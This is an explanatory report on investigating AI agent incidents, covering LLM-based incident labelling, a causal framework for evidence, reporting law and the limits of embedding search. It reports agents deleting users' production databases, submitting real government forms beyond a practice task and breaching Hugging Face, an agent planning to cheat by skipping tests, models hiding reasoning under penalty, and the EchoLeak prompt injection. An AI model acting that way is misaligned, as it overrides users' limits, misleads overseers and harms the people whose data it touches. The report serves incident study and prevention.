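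These bounds are narrow enough to be informative, but they account only for uncertainty about who or what acted, not for the records' dependence on a few publishers. Of the 336 records of generative systems that acted, 24% involved realized harm, with a standard 95% interval of 20% to 29%. Resampling whole websites instead of single records widens the interval to 15% to 38%.

Sometimes it is better not to give an estimate. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list four basic problems with incident counts, one of which is treating missing data as absence of harm. They use the databases as a lower limit on harm, and give no estimate if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

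### How the MIT tracker labels incidents

Most taxonomy labels on AI Incident Database records come from a language model, because incidents arrive faster than people can code them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method behind the MIT labels. A program calls a model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the risk domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The program stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can trace a wrong label to the reasoning that produced it.

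Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A fuller test followed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a consensus label for each rating, against which the researchers compared eight models. For ordered ratings they used a weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement more than a small one. (It would suit the reversibility classes too, since confusing "restorable" with "irreversible" is worse than confusing two neighbouring classes.)

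Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on harm severity, domain and cause. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on the EU AI Act's risk levels less than expected by chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the errors and propose clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The two reviewers' weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, so the baseline was low. That baseline also compared the reviewers' first answers with each other, while the models were compared with a consensus reached after discussion had removed some slips. The researchers improved the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the test, and they plan to check the result on held-out incidents. With ten incidents, changing one label moves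 a percentage by ten points.

The sample is even smaller for agents, because only two of the pilot's ten incidents came from the system safety and failures domain, where the Replit and PocketOS deletions are classified. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether a model can correctly distinguish "lack of capability or robustness" from an AI acting against its user's goals. The tracker's page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, reports 1,600 classified incidents and states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

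The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same rating when it read the same incident three times. Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5, the least consistent, 69%. Labels that change between runs make search results unstable, but consistent labels can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### Accuracy, F1 and rare labels

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *RiskNet*, which presents a dataset that groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. They built a benchmark of 2,285 incidents, trained language models on 80% of it and tested them on the rest. The labels include MIT's three causal ones, for main cause, intent and timing. The table gives the results for two versions of the model Qwen3.

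| Label | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: F1 | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI or human cause | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Intent | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Timing | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| EU risk level | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of incidents given the right label. For each label, precision is the share of the incidents the model put under it that belong there, and recall is the share of the incidents that belong there that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. With several possible labels, one can calculate F1 for each and take the plain average, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. The gap between the columns suggests that Zhang and colleagues did this.

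An invented example reproduces the larger model's scores for intent. Of 100 incidents, 80 are unintentional and 20 intentional. The model labels nine as intentional, and four of those labels are correct. It labels 79 incidents correctly in all, an accuracy of 79%. But its precision on intentional incidents is 4 of 9 and its recall is 4 of 20, so someone searching this collection for intentional harm would miss four cases in five. F1 is 0.28 for intentional incidents and 0.88 for unintentional ones, which averages to 0.58.

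The smaller model's results for timing are more extreme. MIT's scheme allows three answers: before deployment, after deployment and other. If RiskNet's test used all three, a program that always answered "after deployment" would have scored almost the same as the model, with accuracy of about 0.94 and F1 of about 0.32. Zhang and colleagues used this smaller model to label the whole dataset.

Accuracy is even more misleading for the 25 subdomains. An incident can have several, so accuracy here is the share of separate yes-or-no decisions, one per subdomain, that the model got right. The smaller model scored 93%, but a program that never assigned any subdomain would score between 92% and 96% if incidents have one or two each. The average F1 across subdomains was 0.37.

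A language model proposed the benchmark's initial labels. Two experts then reviewed each incident, reaching a kappa of 0.74, and a third settled disagreements. As in the registry, reviewers may agree because both accepted the same suggestion.

### Where models and people both struggle

Other tests from 2026 point to the same weak spots. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,118 conflicts between agents and their developers in real coding sessions. On 100 cases that two researchers had also labelled, the model was right 82% of the time on average, but only 72% on the cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 65% of the causes and 71% of the severities. A better model may not solve this if people cannot agree on the answer either. Coders who have only a news report are likely to find the cause even harder to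 label.

Neighbouring categories are also hard to tell apart. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the categories of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. Against human checks, precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which the models confused with poisoned data. Precision was 31% for exposing a system's hidden instructions, partly because real attackers often expose those instructions to override them. When Lambros and Wilson applied the categories to 46 agent incidents from another OWASP project, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

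Researchers can correct a count if they know the labels' error rates. If 100 incidents carry a label with a precision of 13%, about 13 of them are labelled correctly, and if the models find only half of all such incidents, the true total is about 26. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction that carries the uncertainty through to the result. A regulator who wants totals can use such figures, but they don't help an investigator who needs individual records, because the correction doesn't identify which 13 are correct. The error rates must also be measured on similar texts, and Lambros and Wilson could measure precision only on security advisories, not on the 342 incidents that came from AIAAIC's news summaries.

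Two further errors matter particularly for agent incidents. The first is dropping a source's hedges or attributions. In the study of incident responses, a second model compared 375 statements with their source articles and judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others contained this error. In a record about Kiro, it would present Amazon's account as established fact. The second error is mistaking demonstrations for realized harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. Three of the model's 12 full matches for 2025 were safety tests.

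Majority voting does not necessarily remove such errors. The OECD's monitor gives each event the label that most of its articles received, but articles about an agent incident often repeat the same post by a founder, so three matching labels may amount to one piece of evidence.

A language model could reasonably draft values for those of the twelve fields that sources usually state outright, such as the type of action and who bore the harm. A person needs to code the trigger, the checkpoint and reversibility, at least until someone has tested a model on them. Such a test should include extra incidents with rare values, because a random sample of 100 might contain only a handful of irreversible losses. The record should include the supporting passage for each value and note whether a person or a model assigned it, so that an investigator who finds two incidents with the same code can check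 both before relying on the match.

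## Getting the evidence that news reports leave out

Companies could look up many of the unknown values in the seven test cases, or could have at the time. Amazon can presumably tell whether Kiro asked the engineer for approval, and OpenAI whether Operator ever produced a request for confirmation. But an investigator has to know which records to ask for. Ezell and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on this, in a framework that links the possible causes of an agent incident to the records that could confirm them.

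### Three kinds of cause

The framework treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, an approach taken from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses: the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. A fault in any of them can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

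Contextual factors vary with each use. They are the task as the user worded it, the tools, and the information the agent could reach. Examples are vague instructions, excessive permissions, and a web page that contains an attacker's text.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four steps and illustrate each with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website through the payment company Stripe:

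- **Observation:** it overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misunderstands what a subscription is, so it writes nothing to bill customers every month.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one is safer.
- **Action execution:** it writes the code without proper error handling.

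These labels describe visible behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

Most incidents need entries in more than one category. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch and the overly powerful token were contextual factors. Choosing deletion as the repair was a decision-making error. If the agent did assume that only staging would be affected, it also made an error of understanding. No system factor is publicly known, possibly because nobody outside Cursor and Anthropic has seen the relevant records.

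### Which record bears on which cause

The table condenses the links that Ezell and colleagues draw between records and causes.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | | |
| System prompts; scaffolding logs | Yes | – | – |
| User prompts; outside information the agent read | – | Yes | – |
| Reasoning traces; responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
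| **System documentation and access** | | | |
| Documentation; change logs; scaffolding code | Yes | – | – |
| Exact configuration; access to the model (mainly for rerunning the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Tool information** | | | |
| Version, functions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | – | Yes | – |

Cognitive errors are the hardest to establish from outside. Unless investigators can rerun the agent, they need the log of its reasoning and actions to find these errors, and news reports seldom include it. The table links user prompts only to contextual factors, which is probably too strict, because prompts can also help identify cognitive errors. For example, nobody can judge whether Operator misread Geoffrey Fowler's request for cheap eggs without knowing how he worded it.

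Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report identify the exact model and system version, include a redacted log, and describe what each tool lets the agent do and whether it requires a password or key. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive material and hand it over if an investigator asked. This includes how the agent got access to a tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A report that followed these recommendations therefore might not show how the agent got access or whether its action could be reversed, and both could remain unknown until somebody investigated.

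### EchoLeak with and without the logs

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a demonstrated attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public advisories establish how the incident began and ended: the planted email, the disclosure of confidential information and Microsoft's fix.

The advisories include much less detail about what happened between the malicious input and the harmful output. Copilot's scaffolding evidently failed to filter the first and catch the second, but its design is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which filters existed or why they missed the attack. The wording an email needed to succeed is also unclear. The model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified the attacker's commands as malicious and complied anyway.

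Those two explanations could require different fixes. If the model confused the sources, the developer could mark retrieved text more clearly as untrusted. If it identified the commands and still complied, clearer marking might not help much, and the developer would need to retrain the model or block the data from leaving.

To choose between them, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning traces. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences and the change log for the patch. Without that log, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the patch stops this kind of attack or only the version the researchers sent.

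### Records for authority, checkpoints and reversibility

The same approach works for the fields that coders most often had to leave unknown.

| Field | Record that would fill it | Likely holder | Question it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority by access | Permission settings and the history of the credential | Deployer; operator of the tool | Would the Kiro engineer's intended role also have allowed the deletion? |
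| Checkpoint | Approval log | Developer or deployer of the agent | Did Kiro ask the engineer, and what was the answer? |
| Reversibility | The tool's state before and after, with a list of backups | Operator of the tool | Are Summer Yue's emails gone, or in a trash folder? |

The answer about the engineer's role would also settle whether PocketOS and Kiro are a mechanism match.

Permission settings are useful as evidence only if someone saves them as they were at the time of the incident. Companies tend to correct them soon afterward, so a later copy would show the corrected settings.

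Scaffolding logs could contain an approval log, though Ezell and colleagues do not list one separately. It should record the description of the action shown on screen, the person's answer, who gave it and when. The description matters because an engineer who agreed to "repair the environment" has not agreed to delete it. Timestamps in the scaffolding logs could also show whether Yue's stop messages reached the model before it deleted the last email, and so whether the developer has to fix the model or the scaffolding.

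Comparing the tool's state before and after the incident shows what changed. To tell whether anyone could have changed it back, an investigator also needs to know which backups existed and who could restore them.

No single company is likely to have every record. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic could have the model's inputs and outputs, Cursor the scaffolding logs, and Railway the deletion request and the token's history. Only PocketOS could say why the token was in that file. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for this kind of diagnostic information, as many software companies do after a crash.

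### What the logs cannot settle

Reasoning traces can be very informative. In one OpenAI test, an agent wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process behind an action. Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can also lead it to hide the behaviour. So a trace without such a plan is only weak evidence that the agent did not cheat.

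Rerunning the agent is a stronger test. An investigator restores the same model version, prompts and tool state, then compares many runs with and without one suspected cause, such as the credential error. If deletions are much rarer without the error, it probably contributed to them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to do this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also calls for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews could establish facts that logs don't record, such as what the engineer at Amazon thought Kiro was about to do.

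An agent's apology is much weaker evidence, since the user has usually already named the fault and the agent may simply be agreeing. Parts of it can still be worth checking. When the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands, Jer Crane or Cursor could confirm that its instructions contained that rule. They could confirm the agent's statement that it had guessed about staging only if the log from before the apology contains the guess.

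Even the developer's own records may not be enough to identify the cause of a failure. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

Logs also contain private data. An inbox agent's log would include messages from people who never chose to deal with the agent, and a coding agent's log might include passwords. Redacting this data protects people but can also remove evidence. In an attack like EchoLeak, the planted email is part of somebody's correspondence, so redacting that correspondence could remove the email too.

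Developers may delete the logs before anyone asks for them. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a newspaper story prompted an investigation two months after the event, a log kept for 30 days would be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation starts, and set a longer period from the outset for agents that can, for example, make purchases.

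### What reporting rules require

Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a limit of ten days when somebody has died and allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate. The text at ai-act-law.eu requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

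Article 73 does not explicitly require providers to report a chain of events or a root cause, and it does not provide for publishing reports. But the consultancy RSM reads the Commission's draft guidance as expecting providers to preserve logs and be ready to supply a root-cause analysis. The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed the timetable in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, after the July 2026 amendments. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the Commission says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's reporting framework. That framework has no criterion for tools or permissions, so the EU's form could have the same gap.

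Sources differ on when Article 73 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the rules that the EU planned to delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the date of Article 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report will have little practical effect until those rules apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

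The seven test cases probably fall outside Article 73, so the delay matters less for them. Repairing code, sorting emails and buying groceries are not among the high-risk uses. The European Commission (2025) also notes in its draft guidance that the Act does not require reports of incidents below the "serious" level.

The Act's other duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out what a report should contain. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, listed the chain of events, as far as anyone could reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. The final code, published in July 2025, kept both requirements.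 Of the AI-specific rules described here, this duty comes closest to providing what an investigator needs, but the reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

The EU's duty to report AI incidents also has gaps. OpenAI notified the EU about its agents' breach of Hugging Face, but the rules required no independent investigation, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents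 may not be.

The AI Office can ask companies for more information than they volunteer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which would make their logs less useful as evidence. Under the July amendments, the Office can order certain companies to retain data, and its inspectors can copy their records. These powers cover agents whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with Operator. An order to retain data could prevent logs from being lost after 30 days, if it arrives in time. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches of the Act, but it need not publish the incident reports themselves.

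California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, requires much less detail. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The list does not include a chain of events or root cause. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, members of the public can also report incidents, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public gets only an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. State officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting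 threshold, so an ordinary incident such as a deleted database is very unlikely to reach it.

Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on a severe incident must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. These reports go to cybersecurity authorities, not to a public database. The duty could cover a real attack that used a flaw like EchoLeak, but a researcher's demonstration is not active exploitation, and the Replit deletion involved no attacker.

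The United States has no federal equivalent yet. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

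Voluntary disclosure can be detailed. Hoefer describes a case that Anthropic itself reported. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which were processed. That account is enough to code the trigger, the task, the action and the outcome. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to omit. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face breach in August, but Forlini (2026) still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

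### Confidential reports that others can read

Aviation has a way to publish detailed reports without exposing the people who supply them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the accounts in a public, searchable database. People have good reason to be frank because NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages AI companies from documenting incidents fully, and a similar arrangement might help.

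For agents, such a system could publish the trigger, where the agent's access came from, what happened to the approval step and how recovery went, without naming the company. An engineer would learn far more from these details than from a yearly total. However, disguising the source would be harder than in aviation, because describing an unusual product's tools may be enough to identify it.

NASA warns against using its reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many events go unreported. The same caution would apply to reports of agent failures, since a company that kept good logs and reported every failure could easily appear to have the least reliable agent.

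## Why text similarity groups unrelated incidents

Investigators looking for similar incidents usually have to rely on text, because the general databases have no fields for an agent's authority or checkpoints. Programs that compare texts by meaning are very good at recognising two reports of the same event, but much worse at finding different events with the same kind of failure. For several agent incidents, the AI Incident Database's own tool returns cases that don't involve agents.

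### From a text to a ranked list

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that represents a text. A search program uses embeddings in four steps:

1. It splits each stored text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A language model turns the tokens into numbers and condenses them into one embedding for the text, which the program saves.
3. When someone submits a new text, the program makes an embedding of it in the same way.
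4. It scores the new embedding against every saved one and lists the texts with the highest scores first.

The usual score is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

Cosine similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two vectors, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their direction. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) score 1 because they point the same way, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.

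How developers train a model determines which texts it scores as similar. They typically give it pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust it until those pairs score higher than random ones. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) describes one model, Contriever, that learned from segments of the same document. Such segments usually share a topic and many names, so a model trained this way learns to match topics and names. Its training includes few examples comparable to two accidents that share only a cause.

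### The AI Incident Database's tool

The AI Incident Database's text-matching tool was a student project at Oregon State University. Editors needed a way to notice when a new submission was already in the database, according to *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022).

The tool uses Longformer, a language model that the research institute AllenAI designed for long texts. Longformer produces one vector (list of numbers) for each token, including a special marker at the start of the text. The tool keeps only the marker's vector as a summary of the whole text. If an incident has several reports, the tool stores a weighted average of their vectors. Given a new text, it returns the incidents whose stored vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new text's vector.

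The students tested the tool by holding out reports one at a time and checking whether it matched each to its own incident, which it did about 94% of the time. It worked best on texts as long as a news article and gave unintuitive results for inputs of a few sentences. It processes only the first 2,000 tokens, though few articles in the database are longer than that.

The students also planned to use the scores to show a panel of similar incidents on every record. The test had measured whether the tool could find the same event, but a reader of the panel already has that event and wants a different but similar one.

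### What the panel shows for agents

Many records now have such a panel. It lists three incidents chosen "by textual similarity" and any that the editors have linked by hand. The site asks visitors to flag unrelated matches. The table shows the panels for four agent incidents and, for comparison, a car crash.

| Record | Nearest incidents by text | Editors' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Image software labels Black people as gorillas; security robot falls into a fountain; YouTube bans a chess channel | Gemini agent deletes files |
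| Kiro | The same three | None |
| PocketOS | Game AI makes a game unbalanced; security robot falls into a fountain; The DAO hack | None |
| Gemini command-line agent | Image software labels Black people as gorillas; Wikipedia bots get stuck in a loop; Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist messages | Replit |
| Tesla hits a parked fire truck in California | Collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes; driver asleep in a Tesla; Waymo car and bus collide | Tesla hits a parked fire truck in Indiana |

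None of the matches for the four agent incidents involves deleted data. The AI Incident Database lists the same three matches for Replit and Kiro, starting with a photo-labelling error from 2015. Two different incidents are unlikely to share all three by chance among so many records, so the vectors for Replit and Kiro probably contain little about either case beyond the fact that an AI product did something embarrassing. The fountain robot also appears among the matches for PocketOS, along with the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain.

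The AI Incident Database's editors found a better match for the Replit case than text similarity did. They linked it to *Incident 1178*, in which a Gemini agent failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwrote all but one of a product manager's files. The two cases may not have the same mechanism, but in both a coding agent destroyed its user's data, apparently after misjudging the state of the system. The database's record for OpenClaw has no text matches.

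Ten incidents fill the 15 places in the five panels. None happened after June 2020, and each has at least six reports, while the Gemini record has only one. Broce and colleagues noted that incidents with few reports might be less likely to get high scores, and averaging could explain why.

Suppose that each report's vector is the sum of two parts of equal length, one shared by every report in the database and one unique to that report. If the unique parts are unrelated, two reports of different incidents have a cosine of 0.50. Averaging 23 reports, the number in the photo-labelling record, keeps the shared part and largely cancels the unique ones. An unrelated new report then has a cosine of 0.69 with the average. A relevant incident with a single report would rank higher only if the cosine between its unique part and the new report's unique part were more than 0.38. The real effect is probably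 smaller, because reports of the same incident also share its details, which averaging doesn't cancel. Another possible explanation is that the panel compares new records with an outdated set of incidents.

A newer model would probably avoid the worst of these matches and return incidents involving other coding agents for Replit, so the panels are good evidence about this tool but not about text search in general. Even a better search could return PocketOS as the closest match for Replit. That error is harder to notice than a match with a robot in a fountain, because the two incidents look so alike that an investigator may assume they need the same fix.

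### What a 98% success rate measures

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* provides the strongest published evidence for text search in the AI Incident Database. It tests whether a program can match a report to its incident, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the database. The best embedding model put the right incident in its top three for 98.2% of the 475 test reports. BM25, a standard method that scores texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words, did so for 58.4%.

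Part of that gap comes from training. The researchers trained the embedding models further on 75% of the data, whereas BM25 only matches words. They seem to have split the data by report rather than by incident, so the training set would often have included other articles about the event in a test report. That split is reasonable if the aim is to file new articles under known events, but this is easier than recognising an event absent from the training data.

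Details in news articles also help match reports of the same incident. In the paper's example, two reports describe a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Their headlines give different casualty figures, 54 workers treated and 24 sent to hospital, but both mention Amazon and bear repellent. Few other articles in the database probably mention both. With titles alone, the success rate fell from 98.2% to 77.2%, so the longer text evidently supplied many of the useful details.

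This test measures how well a program matches reports of the same event, not how well it finds incidents with the same mechanism. A program that was good at finding shared mechanisms could even lose points. If another company's robot had pierced a tin of paint for the same reason, an engineer would want to see that case, but a program that filled its top three places with such cases and left out the bear repellent incident would fail the test. The paper acknowledges that relying on similarity of meaning may miss causal mechanisms that a report does not explicitly describe.

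### Three cases in seven words each

A small example shows how a search can put the wrong pair together. Suppose that seven distinct words represent each case:

- **Replit:** agent, founder, deleted, production, database, code, freeze
- **PocketOS:** agent, founder, deleted, production, database, overbroad, token
- **Kiro:** tool, engineer, deleted, environment, outage, misconfigured, permissions

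The three lists contain 15 different words. Each case becomes a list of 15 numbers, with a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the products gives the number of shared words. Each list has seven ones, so its length is √7, and the cosine is the number of shared words divided by seven:

- Replit and PocketOS share five words: 5 / (√7 × √7) = 5/7 = 0.71
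- PocketOS and Kiro share one word: 1 / (√7 × √7) = 1/7 = 0.14

In both the PocketOS and Kiro incidents, the agent had more access than its task required. The similarity score doesn't reflect this because "overbroad token" and "misconfigured permissions" share no words. PocketOS and Kiro score 0.14, the same as Replit and Kiro, even though the Replit agent didn't have excess access.

Learned embeddings reduce this problem because they can assign similar numbers to different words with related meanings. A good model could well place Amazon's phrase about Kiro, "broader permissions than expected", close to the PocketOS record's description of a "broadly scoped" token.

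Even if the model treated the two descriptions of access as synonyms, PocketOS and Kiro would share only three words out of seven and score 0.43, still far below 0.71. The founder, the production database and the word "agent" would still outweigh the access. To reverse the order, the search would have to give the words about access more weight than the others.

### Surface and structure

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983 distinguishes the attributes of things from the relations between them. A planet and an electron have very different attributes, such as size, but a planet orbits the sun and, in the simple picture of an atom, an electron orbits the nucleus. Researchers often call the two kinds of resemblance surface similarity and structural similarity.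 Combining them gives four kinds of pair, and the incidents already described can illustrate each:

| | Similar relations | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar attributes** | Literal similarity: the two Teslas that hit parked fire trucks | Mere appearance: Replit and PocketOS |
| **Different attributes** | Analogy: the trading bot and the Brazilian court petition, where outsiders planted commands for an AI system | No similarity: PocketOS and the fountain robot |

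The theory treats both kinds of similarity as matters of degree. Replit and PocketOS share some relations, since each agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. PocketOS and Kiro fall between literal similarity and analogy.

People also struggle to recall analogies. In experiments published in 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who splits up his army so that it can converge on a fortress by several roads. They then asked the readers how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Many readers failed to use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, and then most of them could. An engineer who has read about Kiro may likewise not think of it when a car-rental company's database disappears. A search tool could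 provide the hint, but one that ranks by surface similarity would tend to suggest cases the engineer would have thought of anyway.

### How far learned embeddings help

Research on stories offers a fairly close test of whether embeddings capture structure. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) organised a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, in which programs had to decide which of two plot summaries was more like a third. People had judged the summaries by course of action, outcome and abstract theme, ignoring names, objects and settings. In an example from the guidelines, Anna loses her purse and Dan finds and returns it. A story in which Alex loses a ring and Karen returns it is a better match than one in which Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself.

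| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---:|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Counting shared words | 56.25% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 58.5% |
| e5 embeddings | 66.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, comparing the stories directly | 67% |

These are the organisers' baselines, and some of the 46 competing teams improved on them. The MiniLM model is closely related to the one that matched reports to incidents with 98.2% success, but here it was barely better than counting words. With 400 test items per track, that difference could easily be chance. The stronger e5 model did noticeably better but still chose the wrong story a third of the time.

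The test probably makes embeddings look worse than they would on ordinary stories, because the organisers kept only cases on which two language models had disagreed. People found these cases hard too, and the organisers estimate that a single annotator was right about 78% of the time. Learned embeddings capture some structure, and the better ones capture more, but they still make many errors when choosing between only two candidates, and an incident database has hundreds or thousands.

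Earlier studies support this. *StoryAnalogy* (2023) compared embedding scores with ratings of how analogous two stories were and concluded that embeddings suit searches for literal similarity but not for analogy. *ARN* (2023) built about 1,100 sets in which the task is to pick the story with the same underlying message as a given story over a distractor. Some distractors share the given story's characters, places and actions, as Replit would in a search for cases like PocketOS.

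More recent models have the same difficulty when the link between a query and the right document depends on reasoning rather than wording. BRIGHT tests such searches with 1,384 queries from fields such as economics, psychology, coding and mathematics. *QReason* (2026) contrasts it with conventional benchmarks, where similar wording or meaning is often enough. Scores range from 0 to 100 and rise as relevant documents appear higher in the first ten results. In *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), the model Qwen3-Embedding-4B averaged 64.1 on ten conventional test sets but 16.3 on BRIGHT. Another model of similar size fell from 61.2 to 17.8. The benchmarks also use different documents, so the need for reasoning may not explain the whole drop, but a drop this large in both models is hard to explain without it.

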